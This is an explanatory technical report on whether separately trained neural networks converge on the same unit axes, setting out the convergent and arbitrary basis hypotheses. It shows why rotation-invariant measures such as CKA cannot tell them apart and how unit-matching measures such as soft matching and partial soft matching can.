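# Do separately trained neural networks converge on the same axes? The convergent and arbitrary basis hypotheses and the measures that test them

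## What are the convergent and arbitrary basis hypotheses?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a fixed activation function to the sum and outputs the resulting number. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs are good.

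Two networks of the same design, trained from different random weights, end up with different weights but similar ability. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained an image classifier four times this way, and all four networks classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of their test photographs correctly. The convergent and arbitrary basis hypotheses are rival accounts of what such networks have in common internally. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, their individual units come to respond to the same things. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks arrange their inputs in the same overall pattern, but which unit responds to what depends on the random starting weights. The names come from Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, though the disagreement is older.

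### Units as axes

Suppose we show a network a set of pictures and record the response of every unit in one layer. The responses form a table called the activation matrix, usually written X. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one picture, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the pictures. The column is called the unit's tuning curve, a term from neuroscience, where the classic case is Hubel and Wiesel's finding that neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, "unit" usually means a channel, which is one small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. Li and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "unit", "neuron", "filter" and "channel" interchangeably.

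Each row of X can also be treated as the coordinates of a point. A layer with two units gives every picture two numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a plane with one axis per unit. A layer with a thousand units does the same in a thousand dimensions. The distances and angles among the points are the geometry of the representation, and the coordinate system with one axis per unit is the native basis. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) point out in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that projecting all the points onto a single axis gives that unit's tuning curve.

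In a toy layer, unit 1 detects circles and unit 2 detects stripes. The table gives the layer's responses to three pictures in the native basis, then after the two units swap places, then after the axes rotate by 45 degrees.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Swapped: 1 | Swapped: 2 | Rotated: axis 1 | Rotated: axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Plain stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
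| Striped circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The swap is a permutation, so it changes only the order of the columns, and the layer still has a circle detector and a stripe detector. The order has no meaning because nothing in a layer's design distinguishes its first unit from its last. Li and colleagues note that anyone can shuffle the units of a trained layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and get an equivalent network. A layer of 96 units, the size of the first layer in their networks, has about 10^150 such orderings, and random starting weights favour none of them. Asking whether two networks share axes therefore means asking whether unit 17 in one has a counterpart anywhere in the other's layer, not whether it matches the other's unit 17.

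The rotation preserves the distances between the pictures but changes what each axis responds to. The plain circle and the plain stripes are still 1.41 apart, though there is no longer a circle detector. Axis 1 now responds to all three pictures, most strongly to the one with both properties, and axis 2 measures stripes minus circles. In symbols, a rotation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q (one for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix), so each new tuning curve is a weighted sum of the old ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei write that the tuning curves determine the geometry, at least once the noise in the responses is known, but that the same geometry is compatible with many sets of tuning curves. This is because different sets of axes can describe the same cloud of points.

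Permutation matrices are themselves orthogonal, so reordering units is a special case of the same operation. (Strictly, a swap of two axes is a mirror reflection and not a turn. Orthogonal matrices include both.)

### The two hypotheses

X is the activation matrix of one network, and Y is that of a second network that was shown the same images and differs from the first only in its random initial weights. Under both hypotheses, the networks have learned roughly the same geometry. The hypotheses differ in the matrix that maps X to Y.

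Under the convergent basis hypothesis, which Khosla and Williams summarize as "tuning matters", Y is approximately X with its columns in a different order. If one network has a unit that detects circles, the other network has a unit that clearly matches it. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, which they summarize as "geometry is all you need" after the title of a 2022 neuroscience workshop, Y is approximately XQ, where Q could be any rotation. The second network still distinguishes circles from stripes equally well, but no single unit has to do so. In a wide layer, a random rotation spreads the original circle detector thinly across all the new axes. With 1,000 units, its typical weight in any one new axis is 1 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.03.

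The arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts that the second network's own units match the circle detector no better than an equal number of randomly turned axes would. Some correlation is expected under either hypothesis. With a thousand candidates, one unit is bound to look somewhat similar to the circle detector by luck, and if many units in the layer rise and fall together, even randomly turned axes will pick up that common pattern.

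Both hypotheses are plausible before any test. The axes might be arbitrary because every layer passes its output to another set of weights, which can undo a rotation. If the next layer can read a rotated code as easily as an unrotated one, nothing in training seems to favor either. On the other hand, people keep finding the same kinds of unit, which suggests that the axes converge. Image networks reliably develop edge detectors in their first layer, and Khosla and Williams also cite reports of curve detectors and object detectors in deeper layers. These reports are anecdotal, as Khosla and Williams say, and cover only the units that a person can name.

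The two hypotheses are not the only possibilities. Two networks might not share even the same geometry, or might share it only for some features. Li and colleagues asked early on whether one network's space might be a rotated version of another's, and their results were mixed. Some units had near-perfect counterparts in the other network, while others had none. Groups of units spanned the same small subspaces in different networks, but the axes within those subspaces differed.

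### Special within a network, or shared between networks?

Much confusion in this literature comes from conflating two questions: whether the native axes are special within a single network, and whether separately trained networks end up with the same ones. Here, "privileged" means special within a network, and "convergent" means recurring across networks.

The usual definition of a privileged basis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) and applies to a single network. A basis is privileged if something about the architecture, typically the activation function, makes the unit directions different from all other directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest example of a network without a privileged basis, a two-layer network with no activation functions, which computes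 f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we rotate the middle layer by an orthogonal matrix O and put the inverse of O into the next weights, the output W₂O⁻¹OW₁x is unchanged. The network could compute the same function in any basis, so we learn nothing from the one that training happened to produce.

With a ReLU between the layers, a later rotation can't always undo an earlier one. If the rotation in the toy example is applied to the weighted sums, before the activation function, the plain circle's coordinates become 0.71 and −0.71, and the ReLU sets the negative one to zero. The plain circle and the plain stripes, which were 1.41 apart, are now 0.71 apart, and no later rotation can restore the original distance. In the native basis, or with the units swapped, the ReLU would have changed nothing, because none of those responses is negative. The activation function acts on each axis separately, so its effect depends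 on the choice of axes.

Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to line up with units but does not guarantee that they will. Early evidence on whether they do was mixed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that most excited single units in a trained network, did the same for random directions in the same layer, and found the two kinds of collection equally coherent. They concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the meaning. But they judged coherence by looking for something the images had in common, which is a loose criterion. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced it with a count of how many distinct visual concepts had a matching unit in a 256-unit layer of a network trained to recognise places. After a random rotation of the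 layer's output, the count fell by 80%, although the rotated network, with the next layer adjusted to undo the rotation, computed exactly the same function. For that layer, at least, single units are much better places to look for concepts than random directions are.

None of this bears directly on convergence. By analogy, the side of the road people drive on matters within a country, but it differs between Britain and France. Here are the four combinations for a pair of two-unit networks.

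| Special within each network? | Shared between networks? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both networks have a ReLU, a circle unit and a stripe unit. |
| Yes | No | Both have a ReLU. One has a circle unit and a stripe unit; the other has a unit for the sum of the two and a unit for the difference. Each network's later layers depend on the axes it has. |
| No | No | Neither has an activation function, and each has settled on a rotation of its own that the next layer could undo. |
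| No | Yes | Neither has an activation function, but someone gave both the same first layer and froze it. |

Brown and colleagues found that a basis can be privileged without being convergent. They rotated layers of a trained image network ahead of the activation function, froze them and retrained the layers above. The retraining failed to recover the lost accuracy, so the network depended on its axes. But when they compared networks from different random starts, they found no single basis on which the networks agreed. The case in the last row of the table is more contrived, but it shows that two networks can agree because they shared a starting point, not because of anything about the task.

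The conference abstract *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses "privileged" for axes that are consistent between individuals and between networks, which this report calls convergence. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a similar way, but also treats what an axis represents as a separate question. An axis may recur across networks without corresponding to anything a person would recognise, such as sentiment or grammatical number, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things may also recur. Researchers can therefore test convergence without a theory of what any unit means, which is a large part of its appeal.

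### How much agreement counts as convergence?

The claim that networks share axes has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that units in separately trained networks match better than they would if the axes were randomly rotated. The strong claim is that all networks trained on a given task reach the same basis, apart from the order of the units. Khosla and Williams defend the weak claim, writing that networks reach "similar (though obviously not identical) bases". Brown and colleagues deny the strong claim because the correlation between best-matched units in their networks stayed far below 1. These two conclusions are compatible, and many real networks may well satisfy both.

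The arbitrary basis hypothesis, taken literally, is the more exposed of the two. It allows the native axes no advantage whatever over random ones, so a small advantage is enough to refute it if it turns up reliably. Refuting it in that way establishes only the weak claim, however, and leaves nearly the whole range between "slightly better than chance" and "identical" still open. De Varda and colleagues place language models in that range with the phrase "partially canonical". The size of the agreement is thus a separate matter from its existence, and a tiny effect with an impressive p-value should not pass for a common basis. (A warning about terms: Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, also speak of "weak" and "strong" alignment, but by weak they mean that one network's responses are a linear function of the other's, up to a constant shift, and by strong that the units themselves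 correspond.)

The answer matters partly for research methods. Much interpretability research and neuroscience works by picking a single unit or neuron and finding out what it responds to. De Varda and colleagues argue that if axes are fully arbitrary, such work recovers nothing that a random direction would not. That is right if the axes are arbitrary within the network. If they are privileged but not convergent, studying single units still reveals something about that network, as the 80% drop found by Bau and colleagues suggests, but the findings may not carry over to the next network trained from a different start. If the axes are convergent, it would be worth compiling a catalogue of units once and reusing it for other networks. The usual ways of comparing networks with each other and with brains would also miss part of what the systems share, because they give the same score however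 the axes are rotated.

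## Why can standard similarity measures not tell them apart?

When researchers compare two networks, or a network with a brain, they don't know in advance which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. The usual similarity measures avoid this problem by comparing properties that don't depend on how the units are matched, such as the distances between responses to different inputs. Researchers can therefore apply these measures to almost any two systems, but for the same reason they cannot use them to distinguish the convergent basis hypothesis from the arbitrary one.

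### Five standard measures

Below, the activation matrices X and Y have centred columns (each column's average is subtracted from its entries). ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. A researcher computes how dissimilar each system's responses are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two systems' tables of dissimilarities. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain scans, single-cell recordings and computer models without first matching each scanner measurement to a model unit. A later article, *Representational geometry*, calls this approach the "representational dissimilarity trick".

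Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from pairs of inputs, but uses inner products instead of distances. The matrix XXᵀ, known as the Gram matrix, holds the inner product of every pair of rows of X. CKA measures how closely the two networks' Gram matrices agree:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The score runs from 0 to 1.

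Procrustes distance works on the responses themselves. It is the distance that remains between two clouds of points after the best possible rotation of one onto the other:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q

Here X and Y are first each scaled to norm 1. A distance of 0 means the clouds have the same shape.

The remaining two measures allow more than rotation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The average of these correlations is the score. Linear predictivity, a common choice for comparing networks with brains, is the fraction of the variance in X that a linear fit from Y explains:

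R² = 1 − min ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖² over all weight matrices B

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) points out that predicting X from Y gives a different score than predicting Y from X. The other four measures are symmetric.

| Measure | Changes to a network's responses that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Permutation, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts |
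| Linear CKA | Permutation, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts |
| Procrustes distance | Permutation, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, shifts |
| CCA | All of the above, and every other invertible linear map, such as stretching one axis |
| Linear predictivity | For the predictor Y, the same as CCA; for the target X, the same as CKA |

(Uniform scaling multiplies every response by the same positive number. A shift adds a constant to all of one unit's responses.)

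The 2008 version of RSA is a partial exception. It compared response patterns by their correlation across units, not by Euclidean distance, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists it as not invariant to rotation. Correlation subtracts each pattern's average over all the units, so rotating the direction that weights every unit equally can change the result. Rotations that keep this direction fixed still have no effect. In a layer of 1,000 units, that covers every rotation of the other 999 dimensions, so we learn very little from this exception about the tuning of single units.

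Linear predictivity also varies in practice. When Khosla and Williams applied it to brain scans, they added a penalty on large weights, which narrows the predictor's invariance from all invertible linear maps to rotations and reflections. They also averaged the correlation between predicted and measured responses over the points in the scan. This average can change if the target's axes rotate, but not if the predictor's axes do, and that invariance is enough to cause the problem described next.

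### Why more data does not help

Rotate the first network's axes, so that X becomes XQ. Its Gram matrix is now

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. CKA depends on X only through this matrix, so the score stays the same. For Procrustes distance, the corresponding line is

min ‖XQ − YR‖ = min ‖X − YRQᵀ‖ = d(X, Y)

where both minimums run over all orthogonal matrices R. The last step holds because RQᵀ also runs through all the orthogonal matrices as R does. In CCA and linear predictivity, the fitted weights simply absorb the rotation.

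Williams and colleagues give a general recipe for building a similarity measure, which is to choose a set of allowed transformations, find the one that brings the two sets of responses closest together, and take the distance that is left. The resulting measure ignores any difference that a transformation in the set can remove. Allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance, and first rescaling the responses to vary equally in every direction gives a form of CCA. Allowing only permutations gives a strict one-to-one matching of units. Since every permutation matrix is orthogonal, the Procrustes distance can never exceed the matching distance (as long as both use the same centring and scaling). The two hypotheses differ on whether the transformation that aligns the networks is close to a permutation, but Procrustes distance discards that information once it has found the best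 fit.

If we randomly rotate any Y that the convergent basis hypothesis might predict, including its noise and imperfections, we get a representation that the arbitrary basis hypothesis predicts, with the same score against X. A CKA of 0.9 or 0.3 therefore favors neither hypothesis over the other. Klabunde and colleagues state the general rule that a measure can distinguish two representations only if they differ by more than a transformation the measure ignores.

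Showing the networks more pictures adds rows to X and Y, but the algebra holds for any number of rows. Williams and colleagues found that looser measures need more inputs before they settle on a stable value, though that value is the same under both hypotheses. Similarly, you can't find north from a table of distances between towns, even with more towns and more precise distances, because rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged.

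The limit also applies to a current debate about large models. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation, and three later studies offered rival accounts of how much structure the models share. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the accounts conflict partly because their measures differ in strictness. The strictest criterion requires agreement on all the distances between inputs, while a much weaker one requires only that the same inputs be nearest neighbours. All the measures in the debate depend on the responses only through Gram matrices, so even if every model agreed on every distance, we would not know whether any two of them shared a single unit.

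### An example with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, which respond to four inputs as (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The inputs sit at the corners of a square, and each unit's axis runs through two opposite corners. A second network has the same square, but its axes are rotated by 45 degrees, so they run through the middles of the sides.

| Input | Network 1: unit 1 | Network 1: unit 2 | Network 2: unit 1 | Network 2: unit 2 |
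|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

In both networks, neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. The inner products are also the same in both networks, at 0 for neighbours, −1 for opposites and 1 for an input with itself. CKA is therefore 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, as they would be if the second network were an exact copy of the first. CCA and linear predictivity are also 1.

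The tuning curves are different. In the first network, each unit responds to two of the inputs and gives zero for the others. In the second, both units respond to every input. The best one-to-one matching pairs unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, and each pair has a correlation of 0.71. For a perfect copy, even with its units reordered, the average correlation would be 1.

CKA can even give a lower score to two networks that share axes than to two that don't. If we add a third unit to the first network that duplicates its unit 1, every unit in the enlarged network and the original has a perfect counterpart in the other. Yet the CKA between them is only 0.95, because the duplicate stretches the square along one axis. The rotated network, in which no unit has a perfect counterpart, still gets 1. Yamins and Nayebi point out more generally that RSA and CKA are sensitive to how many copies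 of an axis a network contains. Neither a CKA of 1 nor a lower value therefore shows whether two networks share axes.

### Edge detectors in AlexNet

Khosla and Williams showed what rotation does to a real layer, the first one in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The layer has 64 filters, each a colour patch of 11 by 11 pixels that the network compares with every part of the picture. When the trained filters are plotted as images, many are plainly edge detectors, with light and dark stripes at a particular angle.

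They then applied a random rotation of the 64-dimensional space to the filters and plotted the results. The plots showed hardly any sign of the edge detectors. Each new filter is a weighted sum of all 64 old ones, with a typical weight of about one eighth, so stripes at many angles and positions overlap.

This procedure rotates the weights, whereas similarity measures usually compare responses. In a first layer, rotating the filters rotates the responses by the same amount, provided that we record them before the activation function, because the layer's weighted sums are a linear function of the pixels. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance therefore treat the edge detectors and the scrambled filters as the same representation. A measure that matches units one by one tells them apart.

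The standard measures therefore do not detect a difference that is clearly visible in the filters. The demonstration compares one network with a rotated copy of itself, so it is evidence about whether the axes are privileged, not about whether they are convergent.

### The case for ignoring rotation

Rotation invariance was a deliberate choice. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued for it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), when researchers were using CCA and its variants to compare networks. Raghu and colleagues had defended that practice in 2017 on the grounds that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, so a measure should ignore all such maps. Ignoring only rotations was the stricter option.

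Kornblith and colleagues objected that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps ignores too much. They proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a measure gives the same result for every representation of full rank, because some invertible linear map turns any one of these representations into any other. This is a practical problem because some convolutional layers have more units than their training set has examples.

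Their deeper objection was that some linear maps change how a network trains under gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In the simplest linear case, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching an axis changes what the network learns and when. The directions of greatest variation also tend to agree between networks trained from different random weights. CCA ignores the amount of variation along each direction, so two networks that agree only in their largest directions of variation get the same score as two that agree only in their smallest.

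These objections do not apply to rotation. It preserves the distances between inputs, and in the linear case it has no effect on the course of gradient descent. Kornblith and colleagues extended the argument to nonlinear networks by symmetry. They assumed that the random starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, as independent Gaussian weights do. If we insert a fixed rotation between one layer and the next, each set of starting weights has an equally likely rotated counterpart, and training from it proceeds in step with the original. The rotation therefore changes neither the possible courses of training nor their probabilities. This is not guaranteed for an arbitrary linear map. A measure that is invariant to rotation is also invariant to permutation, as any sensible measure has to be.

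They backed this up with a test. They trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random weights, took each layer of one network, and checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Guessing would succeed about one time in ten. The CCA variants picked the right layer between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. Linear CKA managed 99.3%. (In transformers, the design behind most language models, every measure did reasonably well and CKA had no such lead.)

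Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to diagnose a network eight times deeper than their basic design. They found that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

These questions all concern whole layers, and CKA was a real advance in answering them. The comparison did not include a measure that matches individual units, so it is not evidence that axes carry no information. But the assumption that axes can be ignored has lasted. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) still gives the rationale that requiring a unit-to-unit match "would artificially inflate dissimilarity" between systems with the same geometry. The inflation is artificial only if the choice of axes makes no difference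 to the network.

Khosla and Williams reply that the choice of axes does make a difference, because activation functions such as the ReLU act on each unit separately. The argument that the next layer can absorb a rotation is sound, but it covers only the linear step between one layer's outputs and the next layer's weighted sums. The symmetry argument also places its rotation there, after the activation function. Both arguments show that the next layer could read a rotated code just as well, but not that the layer below would be equally likely to produce one.

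Because of the activation function, we could in principle learn something about axes from very high scores at two adjacent layers that we can't learn from a score at one layer. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if a linear map exactly relates two networks' weighted sums at each of two adjacent layers, then the units in the earlier layer must match one to one, provided that the task makes real use of each unit's nonlinearity. They also show that a near-perfect CKA guarantees a close Procrustes fit. But real networks never match exactly, and the approximate version of the theorem contains a constant of unspecified size, so we don't know how high the two scores would have to be.

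## How can two networks be compared unit by unit?

A measure that allows units to be reordered but not blended can distinguish a layer from its rotated copy. Researchers have built several such measures, which differ mainly in how they treat layers of different widths and units with no good match.

### One-to-one matching

Suppose that both layers have N units. The one-to-one matching distance is the Procrustes distance with the search restricted to permutation matrices:

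d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖ over all permutation matrices P

We pair each unit of one network with a different unit of the other so that the total mismatch between paired tuning curves is as small as possible.

Trying every pairing is hopeless, since even 20 units allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. But the squared distance is a sum of separate costs, one for each pair:

‖X − YP‖² = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y_σ(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the tuning curve of unit i in the first network, and y_σ(i) is that of its partner in the second. The mismatch between two units doesn't depend on how the others are paired, so an N-by-N table of mismatches is enough to find the best matching. The task is to pick one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as small as possible. This is the linear assignment problem, and fast exact algorithms for it have existed for decades.

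Khosla and Williams use an analogy with warehouses to explain why the best one-to-one matching between units can be found efficiently. Each unit of X is a warehouse with one tonne of stock, and each unit of Y is a warehouse that needs one tonne. Shipping a tonne between two warehouses costs the squared distance between the two units' tuning curves. If a sender may split its stock among several receivers, a shipping plan is a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and column sums to one. Finding the cheapest plan is then a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Splitting never lowers the minimum cost because, by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, every plan with splits is a weighted average of plans without them. Its cost is the same weighted average of their costs, so at least one of the unsplit plans costs no more.

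Many researchers use correlations instead of distances, because a correlation ignores how strongly a unit responds overall. The best matching is then the one with the highest average correlation. Here is an invented example with three units in each network:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The highest entry, 0.9, pairs A1 with B1, but choosing that pair leaves only poor matches for A2, and the average is then at most 0.63. The optimal matching instead pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.77.

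The serious limitation is that both layers need the same number of units, since otherwise some units would be left unpaired. Williams and colleagues suggest two workarounds for their whole family of measures, but neither works well here. One is to reduce both layers to the same number of principal components, the directions in which the responses vary most. These depend only on the geometry, so a layer and its rotated copy have the same principal components (up to sign), and the native axes are lost before matching starts. The other is to pad the smaller layer with silent units that always output zero. This keeps the axes, but it pairs every surplus unit in the larger layer with a silent unit, even if the smaller layer has a unit just like it.

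### Semi-matching

The simplest way to handle unequal widths is to let units share partners. In semi-matching, each unit of X takes the unit of Y that correlates with it most, whether or not another unit has already taken it:

semi(X, Y) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i of X and unit j of Y. In the example above, A1 and A2 both choose B1, nobody chooses B2, and the score is 0.80. A semi-matching score can never be lower than the one-to-one score for the same table, because each unit is free to keep its one-to-one partner or find a better one.

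Li and colleagues used both methods on their image classifiers and suggested why the results sometimes differ. One network might use six units to cover the varieties of human face, while another uses five. One-to-one matching would pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. Semi-matching lets it share a partner with another unit, which is right for testing whether a unit has a counterpart anywhere in the other network.

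This is the wrong behaviour for measuring how similar the two networks are, because the score depends on the direction of comparison and units of Y that aren't chosen as partners have no effect on it. A very wide layer therefore tends to look similar to any layer compared with it, partly because it may contain many kinds of unit and partly because more candidates produce more high correlations by chance. Researchers can remove some of this chance effect by choosing partners on one set of inputs and scoring them on another, but the unchosen units still don't affect the score. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) reports averages over five such splits for all its alignment scores.

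Khosla and Williams also consider a compromise that pairs each unit of the smaller layer with a different unit of the larger layer and leaves the rest unmatched. This prevents units from sharing a partner, but the unmatched units still don't count toward the score.

### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams's own solution is to keep the warehouses and change the amounts. Let X have N units and Y have K. Each network now handles one tonne in total, so every sender holds 1/N of a tonne and every receiver needs 1/K. The shipping plan P has to satisfy

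Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = 1/N for every unit i of X

Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = 1/K for every unit j of Y

with no negative entries. The soft matching distance is the square root of the cheapest plan's cost:

d(X, Y) = √( min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

If the two networks have different numbers of units, N and K, at least some units must be matched to more than one unit in the other network, which is what makes the matching "soft". If N and K are equal, the best matching is again one-to-one, and the distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N.

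In optimal transport, this quantity is called the 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds of points. It measures how far we have to move one cloud's mass to turn it into the other. Each network's cloud has one point per unit, not one per picture. A unit's tuning curve gives its coordinates, so with 1,000 pictures each unit is a point in 1,000 dimensions.

This link makes the distance symmetric, because reversing a plan moves the same amounts over the same distances. It also ensures the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from X to Y is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. Moving everything through Z is one way to get it from X to Y, so the best direct plan can't be worse.

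The triangle inequality matters when someone compares many networks at once, for example to cluster them. Without it, networks X and Y can both be close to Z but far from each other, so it is unclear which networks belong together. Williams and colleagues found that, with a CCA-style score of a kind used in earlier work, about 10% of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs of networks violated the inequality at least once.

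For the correlation version, we centre each tuning curve and scale it to length one. The soft matching score is then

score(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

under the same constraints on P. The plan that minimises the distance also maximises the score, because the squared distance between two curves of length one is 2 − 2rᵢⱼ. It follows that d² = 2 − 2 × score. The correlations keep their signs, so a unit gets no credit for a partner that responds in exactly the opposite way.

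### An example with three networks

Khosla and Williams illustrate the difference from semi-matching with three small networks. X has three units and Y has three units, and no unit of X resembles any unit of Y. Z has six units, which are copies of all the units in X and Y. (In this example the tuning curves have length one but are not centred, so "correlation" means their inner product.)

Semi-matching correctly gives X and Y a score of 0. But it gives a score of 1 from X to Z, because every unit of X has a perfect copy in Z, and a score of 1 from Y to Z for the same reason. Someone who saw only these two perfect scores might conclude that X and Y were identical too. From Z to X, the score is only 0.5, because half of Z's units have no match in X.

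Soft matching gives 0.5 in both directions. Each unit of X holds 1/3 of a tonne, but its copy in Z has room for only 1/6. The other 1/6 has to go to one of Z's copies of Y's units, because every unit of Z must be filled. The table shows one of the optimal plans.

| | Copy of x1 | Copy of x2 | Copy of x3 | Copy of y1 | Copy of y2 | Copy of y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
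| x2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

Each row sums to 1/3 and each column to 1/6. Three shipments of 1/6 go to perfect copies, with correlation 1, and three go to unrelated units, with correlation 0. The score is 3 × 1/6 × 1 + 3 × 1/6 × 0 = 0.5. No plan can score higher, because half of Z's capacity belongs to units uncorrelated with any unit in X.

The distances now satisfy the triangle inequality as well. X and Z are 1 apart, Z and Y are 1 apart, and X and Y are √2 (about 1.41) apart, which is less than 2. If we convert the semi-matching scores with the same formula, the distances from X to Z and from Y to Z are both 0, and the triangle inequality fails because X and Y are more than 0 apart.

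The soft matching score depends on what proportion of each layer a unit and its duplicates make up. The two-unit layer from the CKA example and its enlarged version, which has a duplicate of unit 1, get a semi-matching score of 1 in both directions. Their soft matching score is only 5/6, or 0.83, because unit 1 makes up half of one layer and two thirds of the other. Unlike CKA, soft matching still ranks this pair above the pair with rotated axes, which scores 0.71. Duplicating every unit the same number of times doesn't change the soft matching score.

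Published scores are also not always comparable, because some researchers use the plan differently. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses it to predict each unit in one network from a blend of the other's units, then averages the correlations between predicted and actual responses. With the plan above, predicting Z from X still gives 0.5. Predicting X from Z gives 0.71, because each unit of X correlates at 0.71 with an equal blend of its copy and an unrelated unit. The two conventions agree when the layers have equal widths and the plan pairs their units one to one.

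### Leaving some units unmatched

Because a soft matching score is an average, a score of 0.5 can mean that half of the units match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every unit has a mediocre partner. The matching may also mislead, since it assigns partners to units that have no real counterpart. This is a constant problem in brain recordings, where some of the measurements are mostly noise. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) address it in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* by allowing some units to remain unmatched.

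They replace the equalities in the constraints with inequalities and fix the total amount shipped:

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N for every unit i of X

Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/K for every unit j of Y

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = s

The number s lies between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the inequalities become equalities, which gives full soft matching. At lower values the optimal plan moves only the best-matching part of the mass, and units whose rows or columns in the plan are nearly empty count as unmatched. Solvers add dummy points to absorb the leftover mass.

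Choosing s is hard because nobody knows in advance how many units have real counterparts. Kapoor and colleagues compute the lowest-cost plan for a range of values and plot its cost against the unmatched share, 1 − s. If good and bad matches are clearly separated, the cost stays low with only good matches in use and climbs steeply once the plan must include bad ones. They choose the value at the sharpest bend, a rule of thumb called the L-curve method. They warn that if the curve is smooth, with no real bend, the rule tends to pick a value near one end of the range, and they recommend looking at the curve or summarising it by the area underneath.

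This flexibility means the measure can violate the triangle inequality. In the three-network example with s = 0.5, the plan from X to Z matches only the perfect copies, so the distance is zero, and the same is true from Y to Z. But the distance between X and Y is above zero because they have no units in common. Soft matching was designed to avoid this inconsistency. The argument about shipping through Z no longer works, because the stock from X arrives at warehouses that Y doesn't use. The measure is still symmetric, and Kapoor and colleagues point to newer variants of partial transport that satisfy the inequality.

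A partial score is also not comparable with a full one. It averages the correlation over only the matched share, s, and lowering s removes the worst matches first, so the average rises or stays the same. A high partial score therefore means little unless we know s.

### How well partial matching works

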